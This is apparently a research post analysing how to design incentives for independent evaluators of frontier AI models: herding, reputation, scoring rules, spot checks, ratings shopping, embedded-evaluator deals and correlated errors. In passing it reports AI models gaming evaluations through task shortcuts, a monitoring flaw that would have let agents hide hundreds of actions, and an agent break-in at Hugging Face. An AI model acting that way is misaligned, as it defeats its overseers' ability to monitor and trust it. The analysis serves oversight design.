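Secrecy matters in the example only if the effort cost is between 0.096 and 0.124. Below that range, all three evaluators work even if they know their place in the order, and above it, they don't all work even under secrecy. Adding evaluators makes the problem worse. With five evaluators and a rule of stopping when three agree, an evaluator that knows it is first gains 0.046 from working, and one that knows nothing about its place gains 0.063. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) cites Gerardi and Yariv's related finding that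 the best committee size depends on how costly and how precise the members' information is.

An evaluator working alone gains 0.30, far more than a panel member can gain when its place in the queue is hidden. Making each evaluator solely responsible for one danger may therefore motivate it better than hiding its place, although nobody would then check its work.

Another weakness is that hard work is only one possible equilibrium. Suppose each evaluator expects the other two to clear every model without testing. Its own flag could then never change the decision, so it has no reason to test either, however little effort testing takes. A rule that one flag is enough to hold the model would solve this problem, because an evaluator that did the work alone would then gain the full 0.30. Heese finds in *On Political Information and Culture* that voters in large elections may also have more reason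 to become informed when others do.

Gershkov and Szentes also assume that everyone involved wants the same decision. A developer that bears only part of the harm from a dangerous release may launch a model that its evaluators would hold back. If the evaluators think there is a 50% chance that the developer will launch on schedule whatever they report, their gain from working under secrecy halves to 0.062, and they stop working.

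Commercial evaluators may care more about the next contract than about the decision. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) models advisers who all want the same client to hire them. The client consults them in turn, reaches a conclusion, and hires an adviser whose recommendation matches it to carry it out. In this model, the last adviser is the hardest to motivate. If it knows the client is still undecided, it also knows she will adopt whatever it recommends, so it has no reason to investigate.

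Hiding advisers' positions in the order is still best in Shen's model, for much the same reason as before. If advisers don't know their positions, their incentive to work has to be strong enough only on average across positions, rather than in every position.

Shen also shows that advisers may not work or report honestly if the client trusts her own evidence too much. Suppose each of three advisers would be right 60% of the time. The client thinks her own evidence is 70% reliable, but the advisers think it is at most 53% reliable. No arrangement can then get all three to work and report honestly, even if the work takes almost no effort. An adviser may do better by misreporting, in the hope of being the only one to support the client's view. A developer that trusts its internal tests too much could similarly discourage evaluators that want repeat business from working and reporting honestly.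 Shen's remedy is to consult more advisers, but in the example with shared goals, members of a larger panel had less reason to work.

Effort is also less hidden in practice than in these models. A developer that hosts the AI model can count an evaluator's attempts, and an evaluator can publish its methods and transcripts. But the number of attempts is weak evidence of how inventive the testing was.

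### When evaluators copy earlier reports

Evaluators that can see earlier reports may copy them, even if testing costs nothing. Economists call this herding. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it separately the same year.

Suppose again that danger and safety are equally likely and that each evaluator's own evidence is right 80% of the time. Each reports the verdict it considers more probable given the earlier reports and its own evidence, and follows its own evidence if the two verdicts are equally probable. If the first two flag the model, the odds of danger are 16 to 1. If the third finds no problem, the odds fall only to 4 to 1, so it flags the model anyway. The fourth knows that the third would have flagged the model whatever it found, so it learns nothing from the third's report. The fourth and all later evaluators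 are therefore in the same position as the third.

With nine such evaluators, the first two agree 68% of the time, and all nine reports are then identical. Nine independent flags would put the odds of danger at about 262,000 to 1, but nine flags produced this way put them at only 16 to 1. The majority verdict is wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 2% if the nine reported independently. Herding also removes the motive to test the model, since an evaluator that will flag it whatever the test finds has no need to run one.

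Concern for reputation can have the same effect. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) studies experts who care only about appearing well informed. The public eventually learns the truth and judges each expert by whether their recommendation was right. An expert who is right with probability *r* reports honestly only if the probability of danger, before they add their own evidence, is between 1 − *r* and *r*.

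For an evaluator that is right 80% of the time, this range is 20% to 80%. If the probability of danger starts at 10%, finding a problem raises it to 31%. The finding is still probably a false alarm, so an evaluator that cares only about its reputation will clear the model. Someone who cared about the harm would want to know about the finding, because 31% is far too high for release under any of the thresholds used earlier.

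Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that experts can't prove their claims. An evaluator with an attack that others can reproduce can report it without fear. Their result is more relevant to matters of judgement, such as whether a model's odd behaviour in an alignment test is a sign of deception.

### Who should report first

An old answer is to let the least expert speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen quote the Talmud's rule that in capital cases the junior judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, gave their opinions before the senior judges. Junior judges who heard the senior judges first might not dare to disagree.

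This order doesn't always work. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, four experts differ in accuracy, and danger and safety are equally likely at the start.

| Expert | Accuracy | A flag multiplies the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|
| P | 62.5% | 1.67 |
| Q | 64.3% | 1.8 |
| R | 73.5% | 2.78 |
| S | 83.3% | 5 |

Suppose P, Q and R each find a problem and S does not. Their combined evidence puts the odds of danger at 5 to 3. If they report from least to most accurate, P and Q flag the model and the odds rise to 3 to 1. R's evidence is too weak to reverse this, so R would flag the model whatever it had found, and the others learn nothing from its report. S then clears the model, the odds fall to 3 to 5, and the decision-maker releases the model. If S reports before R, the odds are 3 to 5 when R reports. R's evidence can now change the verdict, so R reports it honestly, and the decision-maker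 correctly holds the model.

With five or more experts of similar accuracy, there may be no reporting order that reveals all the useful evidence. A more accurate expert can make the final decision worse because the others defer to them. If the AI model is initially thought equally likely to be dangerous or safe, simultaneous reports avoid these problems.

Reporting in turn can be better than reporting at the same time if danger seems unlikely at first, as it usually does before a release. Suppose the probability of danger is 25%, one evaluator is right 80% of the time and another is right 70% of the time. If they report at the same time, the weaker evaluator clears the model whatever it finds, because finding a problem would raise the probability only to 44%. If the stronger one reports first and flags the model, the probability rises to 57%, and the weaker one can then report honestly without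 risking its reputation. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a similar finding by Austen-Smith, that two biased experts reveal more when they report in turn.

If the stronger evaluator clears the AI model, however, the weaker one will clear it too, whatever it finds. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model this does no harm, because the two kinds of error are equally bad and the weaker evidence could not have changed the decision. But if the weaker evaluator has found a problem, the true probability of danger is 16%, and a decision-maker who fears a dangerous release much more than an unnecessary delay would want to know about the problem.

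Reputation also affects experts differently when people may never learn whether their advice was right. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, consider a reform that the decision-maker may cancel after bad news, in which case nobody learns whether it would have worked. This encourages less-informed experts to recommend the reform. By analogy, a weak evaluator might clear a model too readily if it expects a later evaluator to catch any danger. If the later evaluator did so, the developer would hold back the model, and the public might never discover the weak evaluator's mistake.

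### Closed doors

Publishing each evaluator's report puts the evaluator's reputation at stake, which can encourage herding. *Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016) studies two experts who advise a decision-maker in turn, with the second seeing the first's recommendation. The public later learns the truth and sees either what each expert recommended or only the final decision. The decision-maker does at least as well when the recommendations are kept secret from the public.

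If the experts are accurate on average and their advice is public, the second simply follows the first. The published version, *Sequential Expert Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2019), emphasises that hiding the reports from the public makes the second expert's advice more likely to change the decision. This secrecy differs from Gershkov and Szentes's because the next expert can still see the earlier reports.

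Visser and Swank reached the opposite conclusion in 2007. According to Bag and Sharma, the main reason is that Visser and Swank assume the public never learns whether the decision was right. The public instead judges the committee by whether its members seem to agree, so under secrecy the members suppress their doubts to look united. Bag and Sharma assume the public does learn whether the decision was right, which is more realistic for a released model, whose dangers may become apparent in use. If the developer holds the model back, the public may never find out whether it was dangerous, as Visser and Swank assume.

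Both models assume that the decision-maker wants the right answer. A developer that makes the decision but bears only part of the harm may not, and publishing the evaluators' reports also lets outsiders see whether it ignored a warning. Evaluators could keep their reports confidential until the release decision and publish them afterwards, but they would still have reputations to protect because they would know the reports would become public.

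### Sharing methods but not verdicts

Secrecy also prevents evaluators from helping each other, an effect these models mostly leave out. In Gershkov and Szentes's model, each evaluator draws a separate signal at a fixed cost, and learning from the others wouldn't lower that cost or improve the signal. But an evaluator with four business days, as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, has too little time to spend two of them building a harness that another evaluator already has. If evaluators shared their work, a later one could also avoid repeating tests and follow up on behaviour that an earlier one found suspicious but had no time to investigate.

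One compromise is for evaluators to share their methods but withhold their verdicts. Suppose, in the example with three evaluators, testing costs 0.15 for an evaluator that builds its own tools and 0.11 for one that uses shared tools.

| Arrangement | Effort cost | Gain from working | Does an evaluator work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.15 | 0.124 | No |
| Methods, verdicts and places in the queue shared | 0.11 | 0.096 if first or second | Not if first or second |
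| Only methods shared | 0.11 | 0.124 | Yes |

In this case, the compromise works only if the evaluators share their methods before the first one starts. If each evaluator instead passes its tools to the next, an evaluator that receives none knows it is first, and its gain from working falls to 0.096.

Shared tools can also cause evaluators to make the same mistakes, which weakens both the evidence and their motive to work. If the second evaluator is bound to get the same result as the first, its effort cannot change the decision. At an effort cost of 0.11, the compromise fails if shared methods force identical results in more than about 13% of cases.

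Leads are harder to share than tools. If one evaluator notes that a certain prompt almost made the model help with a weapon, the next evaluator learns most of what it would learn from the verdict. Evaluators could submit sealed verdicts first, then exchange findings and investigate any disagreements. Bag and Sharma find that secrecy's advantage over publicity is even greater if experts can revise their advice after hearing each other. But an evaluator that expects a second round might put less effort into the first.

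Bag and Sharma also show that a second round may be unnecessary. Experts who can report how reliable their evidence is, along with their recommendation, can reveal everything they know in half as many steps as experts who revise their advice, and under the same conditions. A report that includes the strength of the evidence could therefore partly replace a discussion.

Another option is to allow sharing only within small groups. Valsecchi describes a model by Wolinsky in which the experts' preferences differ from the decision-maker's. The decision-maker divides the experts into groups, lets them talk only within their group and takes one report from each group. This draws out more information than the experts would like to reveal. AISI and CAISI, which already have an agreement to share research, could form one group and the private evaluators another. But in Wolinsky's model the experts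 already have their information, so his result doesn't show that grouping would make evaluators work harder.

### Can anyone keep the secret?

Evaluators could often guess their place in the queue. There are few of them, they know one another, and they can estimate how much time is left if they know the launch date. Newspapers reported the White House's request that American agencies test first, so if developers had complied by giving AISI access later, AISI would have known it was not first.

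Verdicts are easier to hide, at least until the developer publishes its system card. The card may then show others' findings to evaluators that are still working on the model or that test a newer checkpoint after launch, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. Findings on an earlier checkpoint can influence these evaluators even if those findings no longer apply.

An access agreement could bar the developer and the evaluators from revealing any verdict until everyone has reported, with an exception for dangers that need an urgent response. This would prevent copying, but it would not hide anyone's place in the queue. In the example, an evaluator that knows it is first or second gains only 0.096 from working, even if it has seen no other report.

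The current practice of simultaneous testing has similar effects. Evaluators can't copy reports that don't exist yet, but each knows that others are doing overlapping work. If evaluators compete to be the first to announce a vulnerability, secrecy could even reduce effort, as it does among the rivals in Bai's model.

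## Paying for honest reports

An evaluator may do the work, learn the truth and still report something else. A client can try to prevent this by tying the evaluator's pay to the accuracy of its report, but it is hard to find out how accurate the report was.

### Pressure towards clean reports and towards flags

A flag delays the launch and costs the developer money, so a commercial firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to return a clean report. A non-profit that charges nothing is in a similar position if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Evaluators also have reasons to flag a model. They can expect much of the blame if they clear one that later does harm, and an alarming result brings more publicity than a reassuring one.

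Either kind of pressure can make a report useless. Suppose an evaluator loses 14 in reputation if it clears a dangerous model and 1 if it flags a safe one. The decision-maker's losses in the shared example are in the same ratio, so both want the model flagged when the probability of danger is above 6.7%. That probability again starts at 20%, and the evaluator's tests either raise it to 67% or lower it to 5.3%.

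Suppose the developer holds back flagged models, so that only one false alarm in ten is discovered. The expected loss from flagging a safe model falls to 0.1, and the evaluator flags any model whose probability of danger is above 0.7%. It will flag this model even if its tests find nothing. If instead every flag, right or wrong, costs the evaluator 10 in lost contracts, it flags only above 73% and will clear this model even if its tests find a problem.

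Outsiders can rarely tell which pressure is stronger. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic employees and investors. METR denies taking money from AI companies or their executives. Some of its findings have been uncomfortable for Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. That attention isn't evidence that the report exaggerated, since an accurate report of the same finding would have attracted it too.

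### Paying by what later proves true

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to how well a stated probability matches what happens. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 to check weather forecasts. In one version, an evaluator that reports a probability of danger *r* receives

1 − (*r* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the model proves dangerous and 0 if it proves safe. If the evaluator believes that the probability is *p*, its expected payment is

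1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The last term is what the evaluator expects to lose by misreporting. It is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so the evaluator expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. The middle term gives it a reason to test, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as evidence moves *p* towards 0 or 100%. In the shared example, an evaluator that reports 20% without testing expects to earn 0.84. One that tests expects to earn about 0.91 on average, a gain of 0.069.

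If testing costs 100, the client therefore has to scale the payments up until the maximum is about 1,450. A fixed entry charge could recover most of this money without changing the incentives. But an evaluator that only just covered its costs would then owe more than 1,000 each time it cleared a model that proved dangerous, and a small non-profit could hardly take that risk.

The larger problem is that nobody may ever learn *x*. If the developer withholds a model, nobody can observe whether it would have done harm outside the company. Even after release, a dangerous model can look safe for years because nobody has yet misused it.

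The client could pay a fixed fee whenever the developer withholds the model. Suppose there is one evaluator, the maximum payment is scaled to 1, and the developer releases the model if the reported probability is below 6.7%. An evaluator that has found a problem can expect 0.42 by reporting a probability just under the threshold, so it will hide the problem if the fee is lower than that. An evaluator that has found nothing can expect 0.95 by saying so, and will falsely report a problem if the fee is higher. A fee of 0.9 removes both incentives to misreport, but testing the model then earns the evaluator only 0.04 more than reporting a problem without testing.

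*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reward forecasters for reporting exact probabilities when the forecast affects the decision. Its solution requires the decision-maker to take every available option with some probability, and to pay more for forecasts about the options it rarely takes. A bank could do this by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. A developer would have to release a few flagged models at random, which is unacceptable if they were flagged over biological weapons.

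Scoring rules are more useful for predictions that someone can check without releasing the model. For each attack, an evaluator could state the probability that a second team with ten times the token budget would get the model to complete it. The client could then have a second team try a random sample of the attacks with that budget, and pay the evaluator by scoring its predictions against the results.

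### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays evaluators according to how their reports compare with each other's, so that the payments don't depend on knowing the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed that such payments can make honesty an equilibrium. If the other evaluators are honest, an evaluator's own findings help predict their reports, so the evaluator does best by reporting those findings honestly.

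Paying evaluators simply for agreeing doesn't work. In the shared example, two independent evaluators agree 79% of the time if they both test the model, but every time if they both clear every model without testing.

Later schemes subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. The client compares the two evaluators' reports on the same model, then compares one evaluator's report on that model with the other's report on a different model. Honest evaluators agree 79% of the time in the first comparison and 64% in the second, which gives them a score of 0.16. Evaluators that clear every model agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0.

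But two evaluators can still beat this scheme without testing, by relying on the same public signal. Suppose both flag a model whenever the developer's published hacking score is unusually high, and this happens for 24% of models, the same share that honest evaluators would flag. They agree every time about the same model and 64% of the time about different ones, so their score is 0.36, more than twice what they would earn by testing.

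Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable under peer prediction if evaluators can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe about what they are evaluating. In their main example, students who mark one another's essays are supposed to judge the argument, but they could agree just as reliably by marking the prose style.

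Their remedy is to check each report, with some probability, against that of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. If a report is checked, the reviewer's payment depends on agreement with the trusted evaluation. Otherwise the reviewer gets a flat payment. Gao and colleagues also considered using peer prediction for the unchecked reports, but for a large set of peer-prediction schemes, this needs more trusted evaluations than the flat payment does. Peer prediction rewards reviewers for coordinating, and the checks have to outweigh that reward before they encourage any work.

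AI evaluators can easily draw on signals such as system cards, benchmark scores and the developer's reputation. A client that pays them for agreeing with one another may therefore get identical reports based on material it could have read itself.

### Spot checks

The share of reports a client must check depends on the penalty for inventing a report and on how often a check exposes an invented one. Suppose honest work costs an evaluator 100, the penalty is 1,000, and a check exposes an invented report 40% of the time. If the client checks a share *q* of reports, the expected penalty for inventing one is *q* × 0.4 × 1,000, or 400*q*. This must at least equal the 100 the evaluator would save by not doing the work, so the client has to check at least 25% of reports.

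The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| A check exposes 80% of invented reports | 12.5% |
| A check also faults 10% of honest reports by mistake | 33% |
| The evaluator can lose no more than 400 | 62.5% |
| The evaluator can lose no more than 200 | Even 100% is too little |
| An invented clean report also wins business worth 300 | 100% |

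Checks at a rate of 25% would expose only one invented report in ten, so the scheme relies on a penalty large enough to deter evaluators from inventing reports. A non-profit may have little money to lose, but a client could exclude it from future work. That threat is effective only if the client, not the developer, decides who gets the work.

The client can save money by checking mainly clean reports, since the developer will usually examine a flag closely anyway. In the shared example, 76% of honest reports are clean, so checking a quarter of those means checking 19% of all reports. But most evaluators report on only a few frontier models a year, and might report dishonestly and hope to avoid a check. The client could instead recheck a random quarter of the trials in every report, which would require the developer to preserve the tested checkpoint.

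Made-up results are also easier to expose than half-hearted elicitation. If a second team gets a model to complete an attack after the first team failed to, the first team may have been lazy, or the second may have been more skilful or lucky. Checks of elicitation will therefore probably expose less than 40% of poor work, and some honest evaluators will be wrongly blamed.

The last row of the table shows that commercial pressure can make spot checks inadequate. When a clean report wins the evaluator more business, the client has to check every report to remove the temptation to misreport. It may be cheaper to stop the evaluator's business from depending on what the report finds.

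### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of such a reform on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

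The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants, without warning the auditors, and repeated about 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these back-checks.

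Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Auditors who worked in both halves of the experiment at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

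Pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. Truthful reports might have reduced pollution much less if they had gone to someone with no power over the plants.

The experiment is the best evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks an inspector can make reports more honest. But it introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Measuring smoke is also more routine than testing an AI model. Gujarat's auditors could all do the same job, but a client who assigned AI evaluators at random might send a specialist in AI deception to test for biological risk. The client would have to choose at random from evaluators qualified for the particular test, and for some dangers there may be only one or two.

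### Ratings shopping

If the developer chooses the evaluator, the published reports can mislead even when every evaluator is honest. Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings, where a bond's issuer usually pays an agency to rate it. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies that make honest mistakes. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes the most favourable. The more complex the bond, the more the ratings differ, and the more the issuer gains by shopping around.

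Suppose a developer privately commissions three of the independent evaluators in the shared example and publishes one clean report if it gets any. At least one of the three will clear a dangerous model 49% of the time and a safe one 99.9% of the time, so the published report has a likelihood ratio of 0.49, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary clean report. The true probability of danger is 10.9%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other two evaluators will put it at 5.3%. If the release threshold is 6.7%, that reader will wrongly approve the release.

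Evaluators may also lower their standards to win customers. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take ratings at face value and when inflating them puts less of the agencies' reputation at risk. Competition can make this worse because it gives the issuer more agencies to choose from. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its established rivals' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

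In an earlier version of their model, Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay before they see a rating and to publish every rating they commission. For AI, publishing a list of every evaluator engaged might be enough. If a developer lists three evaluators but publishes only one clean report, a reader may suspect that the other two raised flags. If they did, the probability that the AI model is dangerous would be 78%, so a developer with better results would have a strong reason to publish them. Publishing the list would also help if a developer retests a model until it passes.

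### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture in September and one with METR in October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

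*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's own terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises Anthropic's announcement about METR.

| Agreement | Who pays | What the evaluator examines, and who decides | Who may redact | What the evaluator may publish |
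|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information | Its own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Unclear | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; information from staff only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
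| OpenAI and METR | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets the priorities | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve models | Unclear | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, under the plan announced in September | Risks, incidents and company practices; Anthropic keeps some information off limits | Anthropic, within narrowly defined categories | Its findings, without an Anthropic veto |
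| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Unclear | Less than METR may |

None of these arrangements selects evaluators the way the Gujarat reform did. Reuters notes that both companies choose who reviews them. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but the right to approve individuals could also let a company keep out its toughest critics. An independent body could do the same screening without that risk.

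The payment arrangements are closer to the remedies. Transluce and METR avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee. But Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and hasn't yet settled the details. If it is still negotiating them when it publishes its first report, it will have a reason not to offend OpenAI, even without a fee.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to AFP, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic told reporters that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". In Gujarat, the money came from a central pool. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the partnership is not exclusive. Accenture will also work with other developers, so it should depend less on Anthropic than the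 size of the investment suggests.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As minimum conditions, the letter said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. A fixed fee from Anthropic to Accenture would meet the payment condition. The condition on other business is harder for a large consultancy like Accenture, whose business includes helping companies use AI. The payment condition also doesn't rule out a fixed fee this year with an unspoken understanding that a harsh report would endanger next year's contract.

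Anthropic has set similar conditions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they include expertise, deep access, freedom to publish and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how an evaluator could be financially independent of a developer that funds its work directly. Anthropic also compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or refuse to have them back.

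### Redactions and what readers can infer

If an agreement lets the developer remove information from a report, the developer can do something similar to ratings shopping within that single report. The danger is smaller if readers know that something is missing. METR may say publicly that one of Anthropic's redactions is excessive, without revealing what was redacted. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI won't confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

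These terms are better than those of an earlier exercise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A back-check of the developer's claim, rather than an evaluator's, would have been useful here.

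A more serious restriction in Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models, which include at least one of the models it will test. If OpenAI decided never to release that model because of what Transluce found, the finding would apparently remain secret. The public would then see results only for models that OpenAI considered safe enough to release, much as investors see only the ratings that an issuer likes. The unredacted report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee.

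Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers with different rights. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second may publish without approval and may challenge redactions publicly. METR is in the third and highest tier. SecureBio is in the first tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. The prospect of promotion gives evaluators a reason to please Anthropic when they have the least protection.

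Access without a right to publish can still be useful, because the developer may fix what the evaluator finds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Outsiders should give less weight to a favourable report from a firm whose main task is to assist the developer.

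### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

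The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives it a conflict of interest.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for what it agreed to under the White House Accord, which commits it to much less than Altman had promised.

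The strongest evidence is Transluce's own announcement. Transluce welcomes the access as more than outside evaluators have generally had, but says it is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI has therefore not yet kept the promise in Transluce's case. METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. At Anthropic, by contrast, six METR employees have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

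The contrast suggests that OpenAI could have offered more, though Anthropic's terms also came out of hard bargaining. Days before Anthropic announced them, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who were closely involved in METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information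 improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, including those whom OpenAI has approved them to meet.

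## How much several evaluators add when their tests are alike

Two clean reports are strong evidence only if the second evaluator could have caught what the first one missed. Most of the earlier examples assumed this by treating evaluators' errors as independent. In practice, two evaluators with different owners, funders and staff can make the same mistake because they ran the same benchmark or relied on the same faulty software.

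An evaluator is organisationally independent if neither the developer nor another evaluator controls it or has power over its verdict. This mainly affects whether its report is honest. Statistical independence concerns errors. Two evaluators are statistically independent if someone who already knew whether the model was dangerous could not use one evaluator's report to predict the other's. Two rival firms may be far from statistically independent, while two teams at one institute may come close if their methods have nothing in common.

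### What evaluators may have in common

Many evaluators start from the same public benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators, expects most of them to begin by surveying these benchmarks. Two evaluation packages, Inspect and Moonshot, include many of them. If two evaluators pick the same questions, both will miss a danger that those questions don't cover.

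Evaluators may also share an automated judge, often a language model, to mark the answers. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the initial scores implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A second evaluator using the same tasks and automatic scoring would probably also have estimated about 13 hours, which would have looked like confirmation.

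Harnesses, developers' advice and contractors can have the same effect. If every evaluator's harness discards old messages, none will see an attack that depends on those messages. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and if the guidance omits a method that works, several evaluators may omit it too. Two evaluators that hire the same firm's test network will both be affected if the firm has configured it wrongly.

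Shared blind spots are harder to list. Evaluators who trained in the same fields and read the same papers may all fail to think of the same attack, even if they share no tools.

### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose *k* evaluators make errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

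With *n* fully independent evaluators it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0, all *k* evaluators count in full, and if *r* is 1, they count as one. For values in between, adding evaluators raises the effective number towards 1/*r* but never past it, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent evaluators. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for the tendency of people from the same neighbourhood to give similar answers.

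*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

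| Judges | Effective number at *r* = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
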